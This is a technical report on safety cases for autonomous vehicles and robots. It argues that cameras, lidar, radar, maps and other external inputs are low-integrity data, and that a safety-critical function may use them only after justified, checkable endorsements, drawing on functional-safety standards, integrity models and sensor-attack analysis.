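# External sensors as low-integrity inputs in safety cases for autonomous systems

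## Safety cases, integrity levels and the world outside the system

An autonomous vehicle, aircraft or robot acts on data from external sensors, which measure the world outside the system. Examples include cameras, radars, laser scanners ("lidar"), satellite receivers and air-data probes. Builders can test the sensors, wiring and computers against a specification, but they cannot do the same for the road, the sky or the people nearby. One way to argue that the system is still safe is to treat every external sensor as a source of low-integrity input, meaning data whose truth nobody has assured to the level required by the function that uses it. The data may well be correct, but it must pass checks that somebody can justify before a safety-critical function relies on it.

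When a car drives into a low sun, its forward camera can be working properly and still not show the car ahead. The lens is clean, every pixel responds and each frame reaches the computer intact, but glare has turned most of the image white.

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into four crashes of Teslas running FSD, a camera-only driver-assistance system supervised by a human. The crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). FSD is meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the degradation or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three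 of the nine. NHTSA has not reached a finding. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it described glare, fog and dust as relatively common and asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

The defect NHTSA alleges is a failure to notice and to warn, which can occur even when every camera is working. A supplier can certify a camera by measuring how often its electronics fail, showing what it does when the power drops and inspecting its software, but the supplier cannot certify the scene in front of the camera.

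### What a safety case has to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, the 1974 Flixborough factory explosion and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. These disasters led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly that their systems are safe.

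On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless vehicles, which centres on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed UN technical regulation on the same subject, which would require manufacturers to test vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads before release, and to monitor and report on them afterwards. The American standard UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for these vehicles should cover.

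The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a valid case that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". This makes the environment a premise of the argument, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that for a self-driving car the premise can fail without warning. An unforeseen event can take the car outside its operational design domain (the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which its makers intend it to operate), and the car then needs an acceptably safe response to that too. But the car detects that it has left the domain mostly through its external sensors. If those sensors are all cameras, it has to assess the quality of its camera images largely from the images themselves.

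### From risk to an integrity level

An integrity level is a grade for how much confidence a safety function requires or justifies. The best-known scheme is the safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how analysts determine a SIL. They consider the equipment without the protection, list the hazardous events, estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be, and compare the result with the risk that the authority or the company accepts. The difference is the risk reduction they need. They assign a share of it to each safety function, and that share sets the level, which always applies to the function rather than the whole system.

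The arithmetic is short. The rate of the hazardous event equals the rate at which something calls on the safety function, multiplied by the probability that the function fails when called:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a plant calls on a shutdown function once a year and its owner will accept the hazardous event once in 200 years. The function may then fail at most once in 200 calls, a probability of 0.005, which falls in the band for SIL 2.

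| Level | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A moving vehicle needs its view of the road all the time, so the right-hand column applies. In that column, SIL 3 means less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or over 1,100 years of continuous running. That is too long to test directly, so engineers calculate the failure rate from data on parts. Lundteigen points out that such calculations leave out some kinds of failure, which is why a higher level also brings stricter requirements for the hardware architecture, software, working procedures and tools.

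Carmakers and aircraft makers have their own schemes. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avert it. A table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D, or indicates that ordinary quality management is enough. Violent unintended steering at motorway speed is rated ASIL D. Aircraft engineers start with the worst effect a failure could have. They assign design assurance level (DAL) A to a function whose failure could be catastrophic, and DAL E to one whose failure has no effect on safety.

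All of these grade confidence that a product will do what its specification requires. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes the standard's definition, under which a vehicle is functionally safe when its electrical and electronic systems pose no unreasonable risk through "malfunctioning behavior". *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) observes that a vehicle can satisfy the standard perfectly and still cause accidents if its behavioural logic is wrong. An ASIL rating does take the outside world into account, by estimating how often a dangerous situation comes up, but that estimate is used only to decide how good the product has to be. A high grade on a camera gives confidence that it will deliver its image or report that it can't, but not that a road that looks empty in the image is empty.

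### Three things called integrity

Saying that a sensor "has integrity" can mean different things in different fields. In safety engineering, a function or component has integrity if it can be relied on to do its job when needed. In computer security, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authority and, in a broader use, if it also comes from a trustworthy source. The rules for data flow between integrity levels grew out of this security sense. In navigation, the integrity of a position fix is the trust a user can place in it, including the assurance of a timely warning when it is no longer fit to use.

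A delivery robot with a satellite receiver can have two of these kinds of integrity without the third. Suppose the robot is in a street of tall buildings. The receiver's electronics meet a high SIL, and the satellite's message carries a valid digital signature, so the message is genuine. But the signal has bounced off a glass building front. The longer path makes the satellite seem farther away than it is, so the receiver computes a position on the wrong side of the street. Unless the receiver detects the error and warns the robot, the system has lost integrity in the navigation engineer's sense but kept the other two kinds.

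"Low-integrity input" is closest to the security sense of integrity because it grades data, but the grade depends on the safety level of the function that will use the data. The same camera frame can be good enough for a parking display and far from good enough for emergency braking. Even a detector that is right almost every time could count as low-integrity if nobody has shown that it is right often enough, in the conditions that matter, for the function that depends on it.

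### Dead pixels and low sun

Two ISO standards cover different ways in which a sensor can make a vehicle behave wrongly. ISO 26262 covers faults. Following that standard, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. A fault can appear as an error, which is a discrepancy between a value and the correct value, and the error may lead to a failure, which is the end of the intended behaviour. For example, a dead pixel no longer responds and leaves a fixed dark or bright dot in every image. With enough such dots, the camera stops delivering what the vehicle needs.

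Low sun can dazzle the same camera without any fault in it. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases. Its central term is the functional insufficiency, a limit of the design that causes wrong behaviour although nothing has broken. The limit may lie in the specification, as when nobody specified how the car should handle an uncommon road sign. It may also lie in technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range, and ISO calls this kind a performance insufficiency. A triggering condition, which is some specific circumstance of the scenario, activates either kind. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception (the processing that turns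 sensor data into statements about objects, free space and position). For the dazzled camera, the triggering condition is the low sun, and the insufficiency is the camera's limited ability to hold detail against a very bright source.

Harm often requires more than one condition. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers while the driver watches the road and a second camera monitors the driver. In that example, a crash requires one condition that makes the car choose a wrong path, an inattentive driver, and another condition that stops the second camera from detecting the inattention. NHTSA has not described the Tesla crashes in these terms, but they fit fairly well. Glare hides the vehicle ahead, and separately the system fails to detect that it can no longer see.

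The perception literature uses looser language. Possenti and colleagues sort camera, lidar and radar problems into five families and call all of them "faults", including glare and low sun, though they note that environmental interference strictly belongs under ISO 21448. Environmental interference can also cause a hardware fault, since intense outside light, such as the beam of another vehicle's lidar, can permanently damage pixels.

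ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, meaning faults built into the design, but it separates the two because they need different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this split. Engineers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and ordinary sensor noise is hard to place in either category, because the paper found no way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept in the presence of noise using the measures in ISO 26262. It also finds ISO 21448 vague on how to break a risk target for the whole vehicle down into a performance figure for one component. These are fair complaints, and the last is serious for anyone who has to set a performance figure for a camera. Still, the split is useful in a safety case because the two kinds of problem need different evidence. Failure data and self-tests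 can support a claim about dead pixels but not one about low sun, which needs analysis and testing of the scenes that the car will meet.

### Why the outside world ranks low

The root problem is that nobody can fully specify the world outside the system. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that a specification must be finite, so whoever defines an operational design domain has to divide the world into a part that the vehicle must cope with and a part that it may ignore. But anything physically possible can happen, so every such division is wrong somewhere. For a motorway, designers can list the typical objects and their typical behaviour with high confidence and still leave out a cyclist riding there illegally. Even inside the boundary, there are too many combinations to test, and the vehicle will eventually meet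 one that nobody tried.

Without a specification, there is no clear way to count failures, so there is no failure rate to compare with the figures in the SIL table. A relay's failure rate comes from a population of similar relays that wear out in similar ways, but no such population exists for low sun. How often low sun dazzles a camera depends on latitude, season, time of day and the direction of the street, and a commuter who drives west every evening may encounter it day after day. It dazzles every camera facing the same way, so a second identical camera adds little protection.

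Information from the outside world also arrives without a check code. Inside a vehicle, a computer that sends a safety-related message normally appends a short number calculated from the contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect corruption on the way. The light reflected from a pedestrian has no such code. Engineers can and should add a check code to the data sent from camera to computer, but it detects only corruption on the cable. If the camera sends a white image, the check will correctly confirm that the image arrived unchanged.

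Weather and clutter then degrade the data that does arrive, in different ways for each sensor. According to the survey by Possenti and colleagues, fog, rain and snow scatter a lidar's light, which shortens its range and reduces the number of points it returns. Radar works much better in poor visibility, but in reflective surroundings, signals that bounce more than once produce ghost targets (obstacles that are not there). Dirt on the cover in front of the antenna also weakens the radar signal.

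Other agents change the scene that an autonomous system is measuring, usually without considering the system. When a road crew moves a lane, existing maps become wrong, so ISO includes maps and messages from roadside equipment among the things to examine for insufficiencies. Other vehicles' sensors can also interfere, because one car's lidar can pick up another's pulses and register structure that does not exist.

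People can also deceive sensors on purpose. In *Perception of the Environment*, Drasar (2022) argues that much of the literature assumes sensors give an objective picture, even though accidental faults and deliberate attacks can both pull an agent's beliefs so far from reality that it acts against its own goals. Drasar concludes that designers should not fully trust perception. The argument is about software agents that defend computer networks, but it applies here too. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Someone who paints a false lane marking has not broken into any system, so it is not obvious which standard covers the attack, but the safety case has to address it either way.

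People also drive on unassured data. ISO describes what a vehicle or a human driver perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". But human drivers have a century of accident statistics behind them, while the builder of a new machine has no such record and has to supply an argument instead.

### Internal sensors are only partly sheltered

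A motor encoder, which counts the rotation of a shaft, works in more controlled conditions than an external sensor. The manufacturer designed its housing and made the part it measures, and fog or strangers seldom interfere with it. Its data sheet gives its resolution and often its failure rate, and the controller can compare its count with the motor command. An engineer can therefore argue for a high integrity level with ordinary functional-safety evidence.

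What the encoder measures, though, is rotation, and a vehicle usually wants to know about motion over the ground. The step from one to the other is a multiplication: speed equals the rate of rotation ω times the wheel radius r. It holds only while the tyre grips. Engineers express the shortfall under power as a slip ratio,

s = (ωr − v) / ωr

where v is the true speed over the ground. A wheel of 0.32 metres radius turning at 50 radians a second implies 16 metres a second. With a slip of 25 per cent on ice, the car is doing 12. Under hard braking the error runs the other way, and a locked wheel reports a standstill while the car slides on. The encoder has no fault in any of these cases. The road surface has got into the measurement through the tyre.

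An integrity grade applies to the claim drawn from a reading, and the device alone does not determine it. An encoder can provide enough evidence for a high grade on the claim that a wheel has turned forty times, but the claim that the car has moved eighty metres needs other evidence that the tyre gripped before it can receive a high grade.

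## Listing the inputs and marking which cannot be trusted

An assessor cannot grade a vehicle's inputs from data sheets alone, because a wheel encoder can support one claim to a high grade and another barely at all. For each input, the assessor has to ask what claim the system uses it to support and who has assured that claim. This requires a complete list of inputs, which depends on where the assessor draws the system boundary.

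For listing inputs, the system boundary has to run through the air in front of every lens, antenna and laser window, and between the tyres and the road, because the builder cannot specify what lies beyond it. With a boundary around only the hardware that the builder buys and assembles, the drawing shows a camera as a part with a supplier, an ASIL and a cable to the computer, but leaves out the scene in front of the lens.

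It helps to list the inputs in two passes, because each finds some that the other misses. In one, engineers start at the outputs that can hurt somebody (drive, brakes, steering, perhaps a powered door) and trace each value back through the software until they reach something the builder doesn't control. In the other, they walk round the vehicle and write down every opening through which information could enter. The walk-round misses the map, which has no opening in the bodywork, but the trace finds it. The walk-round also finds the diagnostic socket, which the trace misses because no braking function is supposed to use it.

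A full inventory includes outside information that enters before the vehicle moves, such as calibration values, software updates and the images used to train the object detector. The table below covers only what arrives during a delivery round, for an imaginary driverless van that carries groceries, some of them chilled, through a town. An input is "high" if someone has assured the data to the level that braking and steering need, and "low" otherwise.

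| Input | Source | Who vouches for it | Label | Functions that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Light from the scene | The supplier, for the electronics; nobody for the scene | Low | Emergency braking, lane keeping, reading traffic lights |
| Lidar | Echoes of the van's own laser pulses | The supplier, for timing the echoes; nobody for what returned them | Low | Emergency braking, finding position on the map |
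| Radar | Echoes of the van's own radio waves | The supplier, for the electronics; nobody for ghost targets | Low | Emergency braking, following distance |
| Satellite positioning | Radio signals that reach the street past buildings | The satellite operator, for the broadcast; nobody for reflections | Low | Finding position, routing |
| Map | A survey on some earlier date | The map supplier, for that date; nobody for today | Low | Routing, speed limits, finding position |
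| Messages from other vehicles | Each sender's estimate of its own position and speed | A certificate authority, for who sent it; nobody for the content | Low | Warning of traffic hidden from view |
| Wheel speed | Rotation of the van's wheels | The supplier, for rotation; nobody for grip | High for rotation, low for speed over the ground | Anti-lock braking, speed control, finding position |
| Remote operator | A person watching the van's video | The fleet company, for identity and training | Low | Permission to pass an obstacle |
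| Cargo thermometer | Air in the chilled compartment | The supplier, to ordinary commercial quality | Low | Refrigeration |

Every row in the list of inputs has some assurance behind it, but that assurance seldom covers what matters for braking. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of how to protect vehicle data, uses "integrity" in the security sense, meaning that data has not been altered. Every input to a van could have integrity in this sense, and the van could still drive into a wall that its lidar missed.

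The remote operator's answers are less trustworthy than they look, because when the van asks whether the road ahead is clear, the operator checks through the van's own cameras. Glare that hides an obstacle from the software also hides it from the operator. *A Formal Integrity Framework with Application to a Secure Information ATM (SIATM)* (Anderson, Montague and Long, 2012) describes an air crash with the same problem. The pilots heard an alarm and asked the control tower to check their altitude, but the tower's figure came from the same faulty sensor as their own. The table should therefore record when two rows share a source.

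### Biba's rules and a van that has to brake

Once the inputs have labels, something has to govern which functions may use them. The classic rules come from computer security. In 1977 Kenneth Biba published a model in which every active program (a "subject") and every store of data (an "object") has an integrity level. Writing lvl for the level, Anderson and colleagues give the strict version as follows:

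- subject s may read object o only if lvl(s) ≤ lvl(o)
- subject s may write to object o only if lvl(o) ≤ lvl(s)

A program may not read from below its own integrity level, write above it, or call a program of a higher level. Data can then flow only from high integrity to low. This reverses the older rules for military secrets, which let information flow only towards higher classification.

Much of Biba's strict policy suits a vehicle well. The refrigeration program cannot write to the brakes, and the brake controller cannot read the cargo thermometer. But the lidar, cameras and radar have the same low-integrity label as the thermometer. Since the brake controller is high-integrity, lvl(s) ≤ lvl(o) is false for their data, so the controller may not read it and the van cannot brake for anything these sensors detect.

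Biba also described looser policies. Under the "low-water-mark" policy, a program may read low-integrity data, but its own level then drops to match. The brake controller could read the lidar data, but would then become a low-integrity program and no longer be allowed to command the brakes. The "ring" policy lets a program read low-integrity data and keep its level. That would allow the van to brake, but the program must validate what it has read, and the model doesn't define validation. Biba provided separately for trusted processes that work outside the policies and may raise the level of data.

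David Clark and David Wilson made that raising step more explicit in their 1987 model for commercial systems. New data enters as an "unconstrained data item", and only a certified procedure may turn it into a "constrained data item", which the rest of the system can use. Anderson and colleagues complain that both models depend on such trusted steps but give little guidance on how to design them, a gap that a safety case for the van has to fill.

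Changing the labels doesn't resolve the conflict between low-integrity sensors and the high-integrity functions that depend on them. If the builder marks the lidar as high-integrity, they are claiming in the safety case that someone has vouched for what it senses in the street. Marking the brake controller as low-integrity instead leaves the van with no high-integrity function to keep it from hitting people. The remaining option, a high-integrity function that uses no outside data, could do little more than keep the van parked. An autonomous system therefore needs some form of endorsement, which is a justified step that lets a higher-integrity function use low-integrity data after stated checks.

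Security researchers came to much the same view about computers in general. Noninterference is their term for the strict property that low-integrity inputs cannot influence high-integrity outputs at all. *HyperFlow* (Ferraiuolo, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) calls it too restrictive for practical systems. The paper uses "endorse" more loosely than this report does, to mean any raising of an integrity label, whether or not the content is checked.

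### A robot with labelled software

In *Secure Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Through Verifiable Information Flow Control*, Liu, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) tried this on a mobile robot, which they built as a model of a self-driving system and tested with a malicious attack. They aimed to ensure that potentially malicious parts of a system cannot "unintentionally" affect safety-critical control, a wording that still allows the influences the designers want.

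Team members Suh, Campbell and Myers had laid out the design in an earlier project plan, *Safety Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Secure and Verifiable Information Flow Control*. They proposed splitting the driving software into integrity levels. Basic collision avoidance, which uses lidar and object detection, is at the high-integrity end. A more advanced version that adds cameras and predicts where people will move is lower, and passenger entertainment and outside networks are untrusted.

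Lidar feeds the most trusted function, even though the table above marks it low, because the plan addresses remote attacks on software, and an attacker on the internet can't easily affect the light that enters a lidar. The plan sets the levels by how critical each part of the software is to safety, and aims to stop the less critical parts from interfering with the more critical ones. A safety case also has to address whether the software interprets the lidar's echoes correctly.

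For the software labels, Liu and colleagues used Jif, a version of Java in which programmers attach security labels to data and the compiler checks where the data goes. In a short example from the plan, the map, the destination and the route carry the low label, while the path that the vehicle will follow carries the high one. A single line of code endorses the route, raising its label from low to high. Without that line, low data would flow into a high variable, and the compiler would reject the code.

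That example endorses the route without checking it first. This may be tolerable for a route, since a bad one mostly wastes time as long as a separate function prevents collisions, but it would be alarming to endorse "the road ahead is clear" without a check.

Labels in software give little protection if the processor lets programs interfere with each other. One program can overwrite another's memory, or monopolize a shared memory channel and delay the brake controller without touching its data. The Cornell group therefore labelled hardware as well. Designers describe a chip in a hardware language, and the group's version lets them label each signal so that a checker can find forbidden flows, including flows through timing, before the chip is made. For an early five-stage processor, Suh and colleagues had to change only 27 of 1,700 lines.

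HyperFlow is the fuller version, a complete processor that keeps a security tag on every running process, register and page of memory. Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved that hardware written in their language enforces noninterference at the logic-gate level "aside from downgrades", which include endorsements. They restrict endorsement so that data can rise in integrity level only if its provider was also allowed to read it, which blocks attacks in which a program plants data it cannot read. But this restriction cannot establish whether a lidar echo came from a wall, and their threat model excludes attacks that require physical proximity.

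The 2018 experiment tested labelled software but not labelled hardware. The robot did not run on the HyperFlow processor because the team had not yet ported Java and Jif to it. The evidence for labelled hardware comes from the work on the processor itself.

Liu and colleagues checked the sensor data statistically. They combined it with map data and tried to distinguish ordinary noise, which they assumed followed a bell curve, from an attack, which they assumed was spread evenly over a range. A simple test of this type compares how likely the observed error is under each assumption. Suppose a position sensor normally has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and an attacker's errors are equally likely anywhere in a 10-metre range. The two likelihoods are equal at an error of about 27 centimetres, so the test accepts smaller errors as noise and rejects larger ones as attacks.

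An attacker who knows this can stay at 25 centimetres, which in a narrow street could be enough to make the robot clip a cyclist. In his October 2019 reading notes on Liu and colleagues, Alastair Reid doubted that the method was robust enough, and he seems right. Ordinary errors don't always follow a bell curve either. Reflected satellite signals, for example, can shift the position in the same direction for as long as the robot stays in one street. The experiment is decent evidence that a team can build a driving robot under information-flow rules, but much weaker evidence about whether a given check is good enough to endorse a sensor's readings.

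### What a compromised sensor can change

Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, start with sensors, which they say were not the focus of the Cornell work. They model a vehicle as a loop. In each cycle, the controller reads its sensors and picks an action, and then the vehicle's physical state evolves for a short time according to differential equations. Such models usually have one variable for a quantity such as speed. Xiang and colleagues use two, physical speed and sensed speed, and in the normal model the controller's first step sets the sensed speed equal to the physical speed. To model an attack, they delete that step and let the sensed speed take any value. They don't specify how the attacker changes the reading, so the model covers a laser, a magnet or a sensor that has failed without an attack.

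One of their examples is a car approaching an obstacle at distance d and speed v. It can accelerate at A, brake at B and reconsider every ε seconds, and it may accelerate only if

2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)

If B is 5 m/s², A is 2 m/s² and ε is 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s may accelerate only when it has more than about 11.4 metres available. If a corrupted sensor reports the speed as 5 m/s, the rule allows the car to accelerate with 3.3 metres available, although it needs 10 metres to stop at its true speed.

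From this model they define two kinds of robustness. A system is robustly safe if, whenever the original system is safe, the attacked one is safe too. The other property concerns high-integrity state, meaning the variables that the designer has decided an attacker must not influence. Write H for that set of variables, P for the system and S for the compromised sensors. The high-integrity state is robust if

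P ≈_H ATTACKED(P, S)

The symbol ≈_H means that for every run of either system, the other has a run in which all the variables in H have the same values at the start and end of every control cycle. The attack therefore cannot produce any sequence of these values that could not have occurred without it.

Their vehicle-bus example applies this to a shared wire. A car has one internal bus, which carries one message per cycle, either an acceleration command or a thermostat command. A header marks the type. Acceleration has priority, so the thermostat can use the bus only when the acceleration value has not changed. The attacker controls the cabin temperature sensor. Since both kinds of command pass through the same variable, it isn't obvious that the car's motion is safe from interference.

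Xiang and colleagues showed that a compromised thermometer cannot affect how the car moves. They put two copies of the car into a single program, one with an uncompromised thermometer and one whose thermometer could give any reading. They made both copies take the same decisions to accelerate or brake and run for the same time in each cycle. Then they used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to prove that if the two cars start with the same distance, speed and acceleration, those values still match at the end of every cycle.

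For the grocery van, a proof like this is useful mainly because it shortens the list of inputs the assessor has to worry about. The assessor could leave the cargo thermometer marked as low-integrity, with no endorsement. But the same proof should fail for the lidar, because it would succeed only if the van ignored its lidar.

Inputs that should influence the motion need a further safeguard. Xiang and colleagues give the car three speed sensors and a majority vote, and prove it robustly safe as long as an attacker controls at most one sensor. The vote in effect endorses the speed reading, and the endorsement depends on that limit. They use the same kind of vote among three wheel-speed sensors in an anti-lock brake, to counter an attacker who places a small electromagnet near one of them. On ice, this vote would not reliably give the car's speed over the ground, since all three sensors would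 correctly report the speed of a slipping wheel.

### Why a wall cannot append a check code

Safety engineers already have an accepted way to use an untrusted source of data, called the black channel. Two well-assured devices exchange safety messages over an unassured network, such as an office network or a radio link. The engineers assume that the network may do anything to a message and equip both devices to detect problems, rather than certifying every switch and cable.

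The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, specifies such measures for automation equipment. The receiver sends a request containing a monitoring number, and the sender copies that number into its reply so that the receiver can detect old or repeated replies. A timeout detects late replies, and identifiers for both parties detect misdirected ones. The sender also appends a check code to detect corruption. A 32-bit code misses roughly one in 4.3 billion randomly garbled messages. The foundation requires both end points to be devices designed under IEC 61508 to a suitable SIL, but the network between them needs no SIL rating.

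Only some black-channel measures still work when the channel is the physical world and the receiver is a sensor such as a camera. A lidar can measure how long an echo took and give its pulses a pattern that helps it ignore another car's. But a check code works because the sender knows the correct contents and calculates the code before sending the message. A pedestrian provides no such code, and if a wall returns no echo, the receiver can't detect the loss as it would a missing message, because it had no reason to expect one. The receiver can only compare its data with other measurements and known physics, which is what cross-checks between sensors do.

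Protecting messages between sensor and computer is still worthwhile, and it can be enough to protect a small share of them. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) studied a vehicle whose sensor readings cross an internal network under attack. With no protection, the attacker could push the vehicle's estimate of its own state past the safe limit in four 0.01-second steps. The paper found that ensuring the integrity of less than 3.4 per cent of messages was enough for strong guarantees on control, even with every sensor's messages under attack. Those guarantees cover tampering on the network, but not tampering with the scene the sensors observe.

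Signing data at the sensor protects it from tampering from the earliest possible point. In *Certified Control* (2021), the main driving software must justify each action to a simple monitor by submitting readings that the sensor units have signed. The software can select which readings to submit but cannot fake them. The sensor units remain in the trusted base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold.

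Other vehicles, like devices on a factory network, can number, time and sign their messages. These black-channel measures establish who sent a message and that it arrived unchanged, but not that its contents are true. In an example from *iSTRICT* (2018), a study of how connected machines should decide whom to trust, an autonomous ship broadcasts false coordinates, which it could sign correctly, to clear other vessels out of its path.

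### Whether endorsement only renames an assumption

A sceptic can fairly object that none of this makes the lidar more accurate. The builder used to assume that the lidar was right, and now writes a line of code that changes "low" to "high", which rests on the same assumption but looks more scientific. This objection applies to the line in the Cornell plan that raises the route from low to high, and to any endorsement that cannot fail. HyperFlow's proof doesn't answer it, because the proof excludes endorsements.

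An endorsement states an assumption the design already makes, so that people can find and test it. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving such an assumption unexamined. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. Xiang and colleagues recount that on many of these aircraft, MCAS acted on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. In two fatal crashes, a failed sensor triggered it repeatedly. The design assumed that one sensor could be relied on, whether or not anyone had written that down. An inventory would have shown that a single low-integrity input fed a function that could move the tail, with no check in between. Boeing's proposed fix included comparing the two sensors.

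Naming the assumption doesn't make it true, and a team under deadline could sign off fifty endorsements with as little thought as it once gave the assumptions. An endorsement is more than a new label because its check can fail while the vehicle is moving. When the check fails, the function must not use the data, so the designers have to decide in advance what the van does instead, such as slowing down or stopping.

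For the grocery van, an endorsement might read: "In dry weather and below 30 kilometres an hour, the brake controller may treat the next 15 metres as clear if the lidar receives echoes from the road surface along that whole distance." This is better than treating a lack of echoes as an empty road, because fog or a dirty window can also prevent echoes. It assumes that nothing stands in the van's way where the lidar receives echoes from the road. An assessor can test that assumption at a loading bay, using a lorry with its tail-lift half raised so that a steel plate sits at windscreen height while most of the road underneath remains visible.

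## Deciding which perception errors matter

Before designing any checks, engineers have to work out which perception errors can hurt somebody. No detector is free of errors, and a check that failed on every one would keep the van parked. An endorsement has to catch the error if the van's lidar misses the raised tail-lift, because the van would drive into a steel plate, but it can let a missed bench on the far pavement pass as harmless.

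The scores that developers normally use to compare detectors don't help much in deciding which errors matter. The best known, mean average precision (mAP), combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real, averaged over types of object. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scores penalise a detector as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing a car 10 metres straight ahead.

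A good planner can't make up for perception errors. Perception produces a world model, the system's current internal description of its surroundings and its own state, and the planner uses this model to choose a path. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, note that the planner has to treat the world model as "ground truth" because it has no other source to check it against. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, a faultless planner may choose a path straight through where they are standing.

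*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares detection scores with the rate at which a simulated car crashes. The correlation is 0.70 for mAP and 0.93 for a score that also penalises a detector for placing an obstacle too far away or making it too small. Squaring these correlations shows that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in crash rate, and the other score for 86 per cent. A high mAP is some evidence of safety, but mAP tracks crash rate too loosely to serve as a requirement.

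A hazardous misperception is a perception error that can lead to harm in the situation where it occurs. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers developed most of the methods below for finding and counting these errors, and the scores from 2025 and 2026 build on the same ideas.

### Guide words for a lane-keeping car

Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which they take each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if it changed according to guide words such as "more", "less", "none" and "reverse". Molloy and McDermid, at the University of York, applied the HAZOP guide words to the information that flows from perception to planning. They dropped "before" and "after" because the planner depends on what is in the world model, not the order in which it arrived. They also added "intermittent".

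| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No, part of | Misses something that is there | A pedestrian half hidden behind another |
| More, less | Finds too many or too few elements | Joins in the concrete taken for taxiway lines |
| As well as | Finds something that is not there | A cloud taken for a crossing lorry |
| Other than | Gives the wrong class | The moon taken for an amber traffic light |
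| Reverse | Gets a sign wrong | A pedestrian walking away seems to approach |
| Early, late | Finds it sooner or later than safe driving needs | A pedestrian recognised 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Intermittent | Finds it, loses it and finds it again | An object whose class keeps changing |

The last two examples come from a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software reclassified her several times and discarded the record of her movement each time, losing the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. The changing label would have mattered much less if the car had kept that record. Mistaking a cloud for a lorry was probably harmless, because the false lorry would vanish as the car drove on. Guide words only produce candidate errors, and analysts need to know the design and the situation to decide which ones matter.

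The analysts work in a fixed order. They first take the vehicle's hazards from an earlier study and describe a scenario, including the road type, goal, preconditions and ways it can end badly. Next, they break the driving feature down into capabilities, the functions behind those capabilities and finally the sensors. They then apply every guide word to every quantity that a function delivers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. They record each combination in a table row, listing the deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, possible causes and any resulting safety requirement.

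Molloy and McDermid tried this on automated lane keeping, without tying it to a particular product. One quantity in camera-based lane centring is the area that the car may drive on. Under the guideword "as well as", the car treats something beside the road as part of that area. This error could put the car on the hard shoulder of a motorway, or on a cycle lane or the pavement in a town.

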